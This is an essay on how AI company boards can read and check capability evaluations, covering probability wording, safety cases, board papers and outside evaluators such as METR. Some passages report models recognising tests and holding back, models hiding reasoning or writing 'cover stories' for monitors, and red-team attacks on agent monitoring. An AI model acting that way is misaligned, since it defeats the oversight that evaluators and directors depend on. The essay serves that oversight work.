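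The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, tries to prevent misunderstanding by defining the terms it uses for probability. "Very unlikely", for example, means a chance below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers sentences based on the panel's reports and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. Of the 65 people who did not see the definitions, 5% gave a range for "very unlikely" that fell below 10%, and 51% gave a range entirely above it. Another 67 people could open a table of definitions at any time with one click, but they did hardly better, at 7.5% and 52%. A glossary at the back of a board paper would therefore probably not help much.

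Directors are more likely to understand a probability term as intended if the number appears next to it. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) summarises a study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the writers meant. When the text included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", their estimates moved closer to the intended ones. Even so, only about 40% of people gave figures that matched the definitions, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu told them that some people may have let their own views of the climate affect their answers. Directors who already believe that a model is safe might likewise let that belief affect how they read its test results.

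The words writers choose for a probability can also depend on what they expect. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* recounts an experiment in which people put a 30% chance of catching mild malaria into words. They tended to choose weaker terms for a trip to Honolulu, such as "quite unlikely", than for a trip to Calcutta, such as "somewhat unlikely". Similarly, an evaluator who expected a model to be harmless could describe a 30% chance of harm in milder terms than a colleague who expected trouble.

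Two phrases can also suggest similar probabilities but direct attention to different outcomes. In one of eight experiments by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, people took "unlikely" to mean about 19% and "a small possibility" to mean about 15%. They then chose a reason to complete a sentence about a possible flood. When the phrase was "unlikely", 91% chose a reason why the flood would not happen, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 21% when it was "a small possibility". In another experiment, "10–33%" worked like a positive phrase such as "a small possibility" and drew attention to the event happening.

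Directors who read that a dangerous ability is "unlikely" may therefore have about the right number in mind and still spend the meeting on reasons why the model lacks it. "There is a 15% chance that the model can do this" is more likely to make them ask what would happen if it could. But the wording may not change how worried they are. In the experiment that included the plain numbers, people were about equally concerned whichever version they read.

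### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

An evaluation team may fear that directors will lose faith in it if it admits how little it knows. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first, 1,122 people read a short text giving an official figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. One group saw only the figure. A second also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

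| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure and a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made almost no difference, but the vague caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their first four experiments, they found that a range slightly lowered trust in the number but had no clear effect on trust in its source. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw an unemployment rate with or without a range, and trust in the number and in its source was about the same either way.

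Van der Bles and colleagues point out that some loss of trust in an uncertain number is reasonable. Losing the board's trust in the team itself would hurt an evaluation team, but a numerical range doesn't seem to cause that, and it doesn't increase trust either. The word "estimated" on its own had no effect, and people did not even perceive the number as less certain.

The experiments dealt with uncertainty about present facts. A capability evaluation leaves the same kind of uncertainty, since the model either has the ability or doesn't. But unemployment figures are an unemotional subject, and nobody in the experiments had to make a decision. Few participants in any of these studies are likely to have been company directors, who are used to reading figures but whose money and reputation may depend on the answer.

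Senior officials who rely on intelligence reports are probably closer to directors. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried putting a percentage on its judgements and a letter from A to C on its confidence in the sources. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that the agency then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages and said they increased their confidence in the agency's judgements, but few liked the letters. The agency kept the percentages and dropped the letters. Only 17% of readers replied, so the result may mainly reflect the views of people who already wanted numbers.

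A board can check in five minutes whether its directors understand an uncertain result. After reading a paper on whether a model has some ability, each director privately writes down the probability they took from it, and the evaluation team compares the answers with the probability it meant to convey. If the answers run from 5% to 50%, the paper needs rewriting before anyone votes.

### Likelihood and confidence

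The agencies Kent worked with eventually adopted a common scale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates US intelligence, and its *Analytic Standards* (2015) divide probability into seven bands with fixed names. Any such scale is partly arbitrary, as the table shows by comparing the words three systems use for the same three chances.

| Chance | Kent's scale | Climate panel | ODNI |
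|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |
| 15% | Falls between two terms | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 35% | Probably not | About as likely as not | Unlikely |

In the invented cyberattack example, the weaker test left a 15% chance that the model had the ability. An analyst following ODNI's rules could correctly call this "very unlikely", even though it is three times the board's 5% limit for releasing the model without safeguards. A company that adopts a scale of probability words should therefore also print the number and the board's limit. Budescu advises fitting the scale's bands to how people already use the words. In British and Australian samples, bands based on ordinary usage matched readers' estimates about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the climate panel's bands.

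ODNI also separates likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that estimate is. A team could arrive at a 4% chance by starting at 30% and running a thorough test, or by starting at 10% and running a mediocre one. Confidence should be lower in the second case because more of the figure comes from what the team believed beforehand. A better test is also more likely to change the second estimate, which matters to a board deciding whether to wait for that test.

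Under ODNI's rules, analysts must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. They should also explain where the uncertainty comes from, separate evidence from assumptions, name developments that would change the judgement, and say whether the judgement differs from the previous one. Readers can follow all of this without understanding the underlying methods.

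The confidence levels have not worked well in practice. A critique from the US government's National Intelligence University (NIU) describes years of confusion among analysts and senior readers. Agencies disagreed about what "high", "moderate" and "low" depended on, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" for most reports. Confidence also overlaps with likelihood, since weak evidence can't support a near certainty. NIU's made-up example of a nonsensical judgement is that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow, with low confidence.

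Directors should send back any paper that gives "almost no chance" that a model has an ability but "low confidence" in that estimate, because one of the two must be wrong. In other cases, the confidence label adds little to the reasons behind it. A director can ask more useful questions about "one team tested the model for three days" than about "low confidence", which could describe almost any test.

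### Confidence in safety cases

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and connects each to evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers check whether the evidence supports the claim, look for "defeaters" (reasons why the argument might fail), and decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable.

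For the cyberattack model, the claim might be that it can't break into a well-defended network, and the evidence might be that it failed on every network in a test. One defeater, or reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, is that the model's token budget was too small. The team can address this by rerunning the test with more tokens. Another is that the model recognised the test and held back. If the team can't rule that out, it records the doubt and explains why it is or isn't acceptable for the decision.

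Confidence here means whether the evidence is strong enough for the decision. Srivastava and Sah compare it to "beyond reasonable doubt", which is a standard a court applies to the evidence, not a probability that the defendant did it. The same evidence could therefore justify giving 50 trusted customers access to a model but be far too weak for a general release. They also want an outsider to be able to reconstruct how a company got from its evidence to its level of confidence. They list several established ways to estimate that level, but each organisation chooses its own method and decides how much confidence is enough, so a director still depends on someone's judgement of how much doubt is acceptable.

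A well-written safety case can be persuasive for the wrong reasons. Barrett and colleagues warn that a case may be coherent only because its writers left out awkward facts, or admitted a doubt in one place and ignored it in the conclusion. Zvi made much the same complaint about Anthropic's August report. AI now makes such cases easier to produce, since a company can generate a coherent one that nobody there really understands.

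### What a director should be able to do

Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they understand what they are approving. Each would write a short statement covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The table shows the five things a decision-maker should be able to do for each of these four topics, using the safety argument for the cyberattack model as an example.

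| Ability | What a director would do |
|---|---|
| Explain | Describe the test and its result in their own words |
| Reason | Say why failing the test is evidence that the model lacks the ability |
| Predict | Say how the conclusion would change if the testers had forgotten an important tool |
| Challenge | Name a way in which the test could have missed the ability |
| Revise | Say what evidence would make them withdraw their approval |

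Directors can defer to experts on the technical work rather than reconstruct it themselves, provided they know what part that work plays in the argument and can give a good reason for trusting it. This is a stricter standard than Delaware law's, which protects directors who rely on reports in good faith and doesn't require them to write down why.

The statement also lists what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on each gap. A director might not know how the test software records a successful break-in, and may not need to. But if the decision depends on the estimate of missed abilities and the director doesn't know where that estimate came from, the director has to find out, defer to someone for a stated reason, or withhold approval. The statement includes any remaining unease as a prompt to look for difficulties left out of the argument.

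Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks with a team of four, who played the staff of an imaginary robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The team could not make a convincing case for the original plan and ended up with a smaller decision, to invest in better controls and collect evidence for a later one. Writing the statements made members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety argument themselves.

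Barrett and colleagues designed tests of the five abilities, such as defending the argument without help from AI or finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written one. Nobody has taken these tests yet, so it is unknown whether they can distinguish a director who understands from one who has been well briefed. Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be particularly important, which seems right because a prediction is harder to rehearse than an explanation.

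They also leave open how a chief executive can justify trusting a technology chief who trusts a head of research who trusts the engineers, and a board is one step further removed. Lawyers may object to a signed list of things a director did not understand, since a stockholder could use it in court. A chair could get much of the benefit by asking one or two of the questions aloud before a vote.

### One result in three board papers

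Suppose the evaluation team has tested the cyberattack model on 20 simulated company networks and it broke into none of them. The shortest board paper would read:

> Autonomous cyberattack: below threshold.

A more cautious writer, or a lawyer, might produce this:

> Our tests found no evidence that the model has crossed the threshold for autonomous cyberattack. However, the model may perform differently in other settings or have abilities that the tests missed. Evaluation methods are still developing and significant uncertainty remains, so directors have reason to treat these findings with caution.

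The third version is a structured entry:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | The model broke into none of 20 simulated company networks. |
| Conditions tested | Five attempts at each network, up to 50 million tokens per attempt, standard hacking tools, refusals switched off. |
| Not tried | Larger budgets, training the model on successful attacks, and a second team of testers. |
| Estimated chance of a miss | If the model can carry out such attacks, there is a 10% to 40% chance that this test missed it. We put the chance that it can at 30% before the test and at 4% to 15% now. The board's limit for release without safeguards is 5%. Our evidence for these figures is thin: one trial with hidden abilities and the judgement of three staff. |
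| What would change the conclusion | Success on any of the 20 networks, signs that the model recognised the test, or a published method that greatly improves similar models. |
| Next test | 14 March, by a second team with ten times the budget. |

Telling directors that a model is "below threshold" presents a failure to find something as a fact about the model. Doctors speak of false reassurance when a patient takes a clear screening result as proof of health and then ignores a symptom. Directors who have read "below threshold" could likewise dismiss an engineer's report, a month later, that the model did something odd.

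Experience with medical tests may even make this worse, because it could lead a director to trust a clear result for a model as much as a clear result for a patient. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people screened have a certain cancer, and the test finds 8 of them and gives no false alarms. Of the 992 people with a clear result, 2 have the disease, or 0.2%. The test for the cyberattack model may detect the ability just as reliably, but the ability is far more common among such models than the cancer is among patients, so between 4% and 15% of clear results would be wrong.

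**General caveats.** Every sentence in the second version is true, but would be just as true of any other model the company has tested. This protects the writer, who can cite the caveats whatever happens, but directors can't use them to tell a thorough test from a poor one. New directors may find "significant uncertainty" about cyberattacks alarming and want to stop a release for which the evidence is quite good. Directors who have read the same paragraph about the last six models will skip it.

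The third version, the structured entry, gives directors something to act on. They can see that the estimate extends above and below their own limit, that nobody has tried training the model, and that a better test is coming on 14 March. They can ask the obvious question, whether the release can wait until then, without knowing anything about hacking.

A director in a hurry could still confuse the 10% to 40%, which describes the test, with the 4% to 15%, which describes the model. Whoever presents the paper should explain the difference aloud.

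The entry is about 160 words long, so a paper covering five risks would take three or four minutes to read. Preparing the paper takes much longer, because somebody has to run the trial with hidden abilities and get estimates from staff, who may disagree. A company that runs five tests on each of 20 internal models a year would need 100 entries. It makes sense to write full entries only for abilities that could change a decision, and to give the rest a line each.

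The paper also has less obvious drawbacks. Filling in the row on what the team did not try means admitting that the test was incomplete, so a team under pressure to launch will be tempted to keep that row short. If the paper leaked, attackers could learn from it which methods might be worth trying, but the company can deal with this by keeping technical details in a separate document. A stockholder who sued after a disaster could also obtain the paper and argue that the directors had known about the gaps. That risk is harder to remove because the directors would in fact have known about them.

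Much of the entry can come straight from the test's records if the team keeps good ones. Jo and Wilson argue that a score is always an inference based on assumptions, and they propose a standard card on which evaluators record and justify those assumptions.

### Whether the numbers are false precision

Many evaluators would refuse to write "10% to 40%" because nobody can measure such a thing. Kent faced the same objection from a colleague, who accused him of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision".

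Some numbers are too precise. Bayes' rule gives 14.6% for the weaker test, which should be rounded to 15%. Kent's first scale had 11 steps, and he cut it to five because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Even "4% to 15%" is too narrow if the experts are unsure what probability to start from. If they would accept anything from 10% to 50% before the test, the range afterwards is about 1% to 29%, and the board paper should give that range instead.

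Replacing the range with "unlikely" would make the estimate no more honest and no less uncertain, and each director would assume their own number, as Kent's colleagues did. A statement can also be evasive when it includes a number, as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was in leaving out how close the company thought it was. A range makes evasion harder because a director can ask about either end.

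The directors also rely on an estimate of the chance even if nobody states one. If they release the model without safeguards, they are acting as if the chance is below 5%. Experts who can't give a probability can often still say whether it is above or below a particular figure. In the invented case, the directors could ask whether the chance is below 20%, because releasing the model with safeguards is then better than holding it back.

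Numerical estimates also let a board learn whose predictions to trust. If a team gives each of 50 things a 10% chance of being true and 15 turn out to be true, the team has been too optimistic. A board can't check the word "unlikely" this way because it doesn't specify a rate. Serious abilities are too rare to provide 50 cases, so most of the record would have to come from predictions about less serious matters, and a team's accuracy on those may not be a good guide to its accuracy on serious ones.

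The more worrying problem is that directors may not notice how wide a range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. The width made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Without context, readers probably can't tell a wide range from a narrow one. The board paper can provide that context by stating what the team would recommend at each end, for example releasing the model at 1% and holding it back at 29%. If the recommendation is the same at both ends, the directors don't need to worry about the exact figure.

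Sometimes a team has no basis for an estimate, perhaps because the ability is new and no test for it exists. Kent wanted analysts to use the word "possible" for such cases, without strengthening it to "a serious possibility" or "a distinct possibility". A board paper can do the same: "It is possible that the model has this ability. We cannot estimate the chance, and a test would take six weeks to build." The directors can then decide whether to have the test built.

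## Whether outside evaluators, auditors and advisers correct the picture

Even a carefully written board paper contains only what the evaluation team found and believes. Directors have to hear from someone else to learn whether the team is wrong. The table compares the people they could ask at a typical company.

| Source | Who appoints and pays it | What it may see | Whom it tells | Can it run new tests? |
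|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Management usually grants access; the evaluator may have its own funding | What the company agrees to share | The company, and often the public | If the agreement allows it |
| Internal audit | The board approves its head and its budget | In principle, all company records | The board | It can ask for them, but rarely has the skills |
| The board's own adviser | The board, with company money | What directors can see and choose to share | The board | Only with the company's models and computing power |
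| Technical director | Whoever elects or appoints directors | All company records | The other directors | Not without the agreement of the board or management |
| Staff | Management | The models, every day | Their managers, unless they have another channel | Often, informally |

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 METR got unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews from 12 August to 29 October. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours of work. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

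METR's list of what it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa, this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. One of the most useful items was the date on which each model became available to most employees. Directors could ask for the same dates, which would fit on a page and show them when staff had started using a model that no risk report yet covered.

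METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It may not have needed access to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was going, but without it METR could hardly have discovered an ability that Anthropic's own tests had missed. It could only interpret the company's evidence differently, as it did when it suggested that the speed-up was "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

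When outsiders can run tests, they may find things that nobody at the company knew. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and also made new findings. These exercises tested monitoring, not capabilities, but each took a small fraction of the effort METR put into its autumn assessment.

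Preparing material for an outside evaluator can also help a company find what it missed. While collecting material for METR to read, Anthropic itself came across the transcripts that led it to discover its fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had relied on AI agents because there were so many transcripts, and that the agents had missed some.

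METR's 20 October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report was a much smaller job. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither.

METR had more information a year earlier, when it examined Anthropic's argument that two older models were unlikely to sabotage its work. It read the unredacted report and an internal team's critique, and asked staff questions, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime.

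| METR's work | What METR could use | What readers could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal critique, answers from staff | Small parts of Anthropic's report, and its answers to a checklist |
| Pilot at four companies, February to March 2026 | Internal models and private information | Little that mattered to the conclusions |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | The internal risk report alone | Nothing was removed from the review |
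| Research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the review that drew on the least material. A review without redactions may therefore mean that the evaluator saw little worth hiding, and directors should ask what the evaluator had access to before they treat the lack of redactions as reassuring.

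### What the public may see and what a board could see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private. Some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. METR reports that Anthropic described its redactions in the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

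The concern about competitors is partly about safety, because a method for speeding up AI research would be dangerous if careless people obtained it. But that concern could justify hiding almost anything interesting that METR found, and Anthropic decided for itself what to hide. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase Brinsa quotes.

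These reasons hardly apply to Anthropic's directors, because they must keep the company's secrets, they have a legal right to inspect its records, and METR's evidence came from the company. A board could ask to see the unredacted draft and to meet the evaluators for an hour without managers present. It is not public whether Anthropic's directors did so.

In the spring pilot, METR also wrote a private report for each company, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. The companies decided which private evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. The staff who arrange such a project will probably receive the private report first, so the board should arrange beforehand to get its own copy at the same time.

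Redaction can still hurt directors indirectly. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that publishing evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing overly friendly ones. Directors without technical training would benefit from that criticism, because they can't easily tell a good investigation from a poor one. If the public can't see the evidence, the board may have to pay a second expert to check the first.

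Sharing secrets with outside evaluators carries some risk. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### How independent an evaluator needs to be

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from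 an audit.

METR's finances are less of a worry. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need Anthropic's money. It was also not particularly lenient in its reviews of Anthropic's February and August reports.

Gyges is right about authority, though. A bank can't make its supervisors leave, but Anthropic can end METR's access. The board could make it harder to end access by signing the agreement itself, so that managers would need the directors' consent to end it or refuse a request.

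Other critics object to the evaluators' views. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. A board can choose several evaluators whose ties and opinions differ, since it won't find an expert who has none.

### When two testers miss the same abilities

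If two teams each miss 40% of a model's dangerous abilities and their misses are independent, both miss 16% of those abilities (0.4 × 0.4). If they use the same methods and fail for the same reasons, both miss the same 40%.

Most pairs of testers fall somewhere in between. If m is the share that each team misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical, then:

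missed by both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

If each team misses 40% of abilities (m) and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.5, 28% of abilities go undetected by both. Replacing the second team with one that misses 60%, but independently of the first, lowers that to 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%. So a board choosing a second tester should care at least as much about how differently it works from the first as about how good it is.

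A second assessment can easily inherit the first one's mistakes. METR's main calculation in November used Anthropic's composite index, so a flaw in the index would have affected both assessments. Before the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic and the partner that built its cyber tests both wrongly believed the tests had no internet access. The contents page of Anthropic's August risk report lists a section with Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Claude might well notice a gap in the argument, but if its training has given it a blind spot about its own behaviour, its review will probably share it.

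Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face. Their errors should overlap less than those of several teams with METR's background. A planned standards body could increase the overlap. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common methods would make results easier to compare, but if every evaluator used only those methods, they would all tend to miss the same abilities.

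A company can measure how often two testing teams miss the same abilities by hiding 20 known abilities in copies of its model and having both teams look for them. If each team misses eight and their misses are independent, they should have about three misses in common. If they have seven in common, the second team has found only one ability that the first missed. Without such an experiment, directors can ask the second team which tools, budgets and training methods it used that the first team did not.

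### An internal audit function

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that AI developers adopt an arrangement common at large companies in other industries. Researchers and engineers manage risks in their daily work, specialist risk teams support and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether the whole system works. The auditors are employees but organisationally independent of senior management, and they report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

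Schuett expects auditors to find ineffective risk practices, give directors a more accurate view of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. An ordinary audit could have found that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors. Auditors could also check whether the company repeated a test after changing a model, and whether the board paper matches the test log.

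A weak test can be hard for auditors to recognise. If the company's procedure calls for one attempt at each task and the testers made one attempt, an auditor who checks only compliance will find nothing wrong. Cotra similarly argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too vague to verify, and would rather have outside evaluators produce new evidence. Internal auditors could produce some of this evidence by commissioning a retest from another team, if the board gives them a budget for it.

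Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can spot bad practices. The auditors' pay may also be a problem. Anthropic says outside evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but employees of AI companies often hold equity in their employer. A board that applied the same standard to its internal auditors would pay them entirely in cash.

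### Advisers and technical directors

A board can hire an adviser much faster than it can build an audit department. Under US securities rules, the audit committee of a listed company may engage its own advisers, and the company must provide whatever funding the committee considers appropriate. A company could write the same power into its safety committee's charter. The adviser would read the test logs, sit in on the evaluation team's discussions and tell the directors privately what looks weak.

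Good advisers are scarce because most people who know how to test these models work for a developer, used to work for one, or hope to. The board also has to get its adviser whatever a new test requires. Otherwise the adviser can only give it a better-informed interpretation of the company's existing results.

A technically trained director knows what to ask without an adviser and can't be dismissed by management. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, is probably as well qualified as any director of an AI organisation. But Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as ARC Evals. If the committee sought a second opinion from METR, METR and the director best able to judge its advice might share some assumptions about how to test models.

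Other directors may also stop asking questions once an expert joins the board. If five directors defer to a sixth on every technical matter, their six votes reflect one person's opinion. The chair can reduce this deference by having the expert speak last, or by asking the others to write down their own estimates first.

### What the staff already know

On 24 November 2026, Axios published evidence that employees well below board level know important things about unreleased models. According to its sources, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release their strongest models, which had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and some feared that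 executives would put profits first.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson disputed what the staff said about the models.

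The sources are anonymous, and people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Mills does not report what the directors knew. But a board would want to hear about models that invent cover stories, because evaluators often rely on a model's written reasoning to judge whether it is holding back in a test. If executives really are out of touch, a board that hears only from them may be out of touch too.

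California's SB 53 requires an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, but an engineer who only suspects that a test is too easy might not use it. Directors could learn of such doubts by talking to randomly chosen employees without their managers present. If one employee in ten knows about a problem, the chance that 20 conversations include at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If only one in fifty knows, the chance falls to 33%. Even then, the employees would have to trust the directors enough to speak, and the directors would have to recognise the problem when they heard it.

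During its 2025 review, the outside evaluator METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle on the risk report or the material behind it. A board could ask management the same question before accepting any report, and compare the answer with what employees say.

### Whether a board can monitor closely at all

*Are Boards Designed to Fail?* (Boivie, Bednar and colleagues, 2016) reviews research on boards and concludes that they are unlikely to monitor managers effectively on a continuing basis. It argues that directors face serious obstacles to obtaining, processing and sharing the information they need. Outside directors are busy with other jobs, boards meet only occasionally, and large companies are complicated. Monitoring seems especially hard at AI companies, since their main product can change substantially between board meetings.

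A specialist committee removes some of these obstacles. It can meet more often, include members with relevant knowledge and stick to one subject. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to its chair. But committee members are still part-time, and a committee that gets all its information from management will mostly repeat management's mistakes. Having a committee may also lead the rest of the board to assume that it is handling the issue.

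Directors could do little evaluation by themselves. METR's specialists spent 1,100 hours at Anthropic, and four committee members who each gave 100 hours a year to capability evaluations would need almost three years to put in as much time. Boivie and colleagues therefore have a strong case against directors trying to follow test results themselves, but a weaker one against a committee that spends its 400 hours choosing who will test the models, making sure the testers get what they need, questioning them, and talking to staff. Those tasks are closer to hiring a chief executive, which boards already do, than to monitoring.

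The committee could come to depend on its chosen evaluator as heavily as it once depended on management. US law addresses a similar problem in financial auditing by requiring the lead partner on a company's audit to step aside after five years. An AI company's board might change evaluators more often, although each new team would need weeks to learn how the company works. The board could limit what is lost in each change by having the old and new teams test the same model separately and comparing what each missed.
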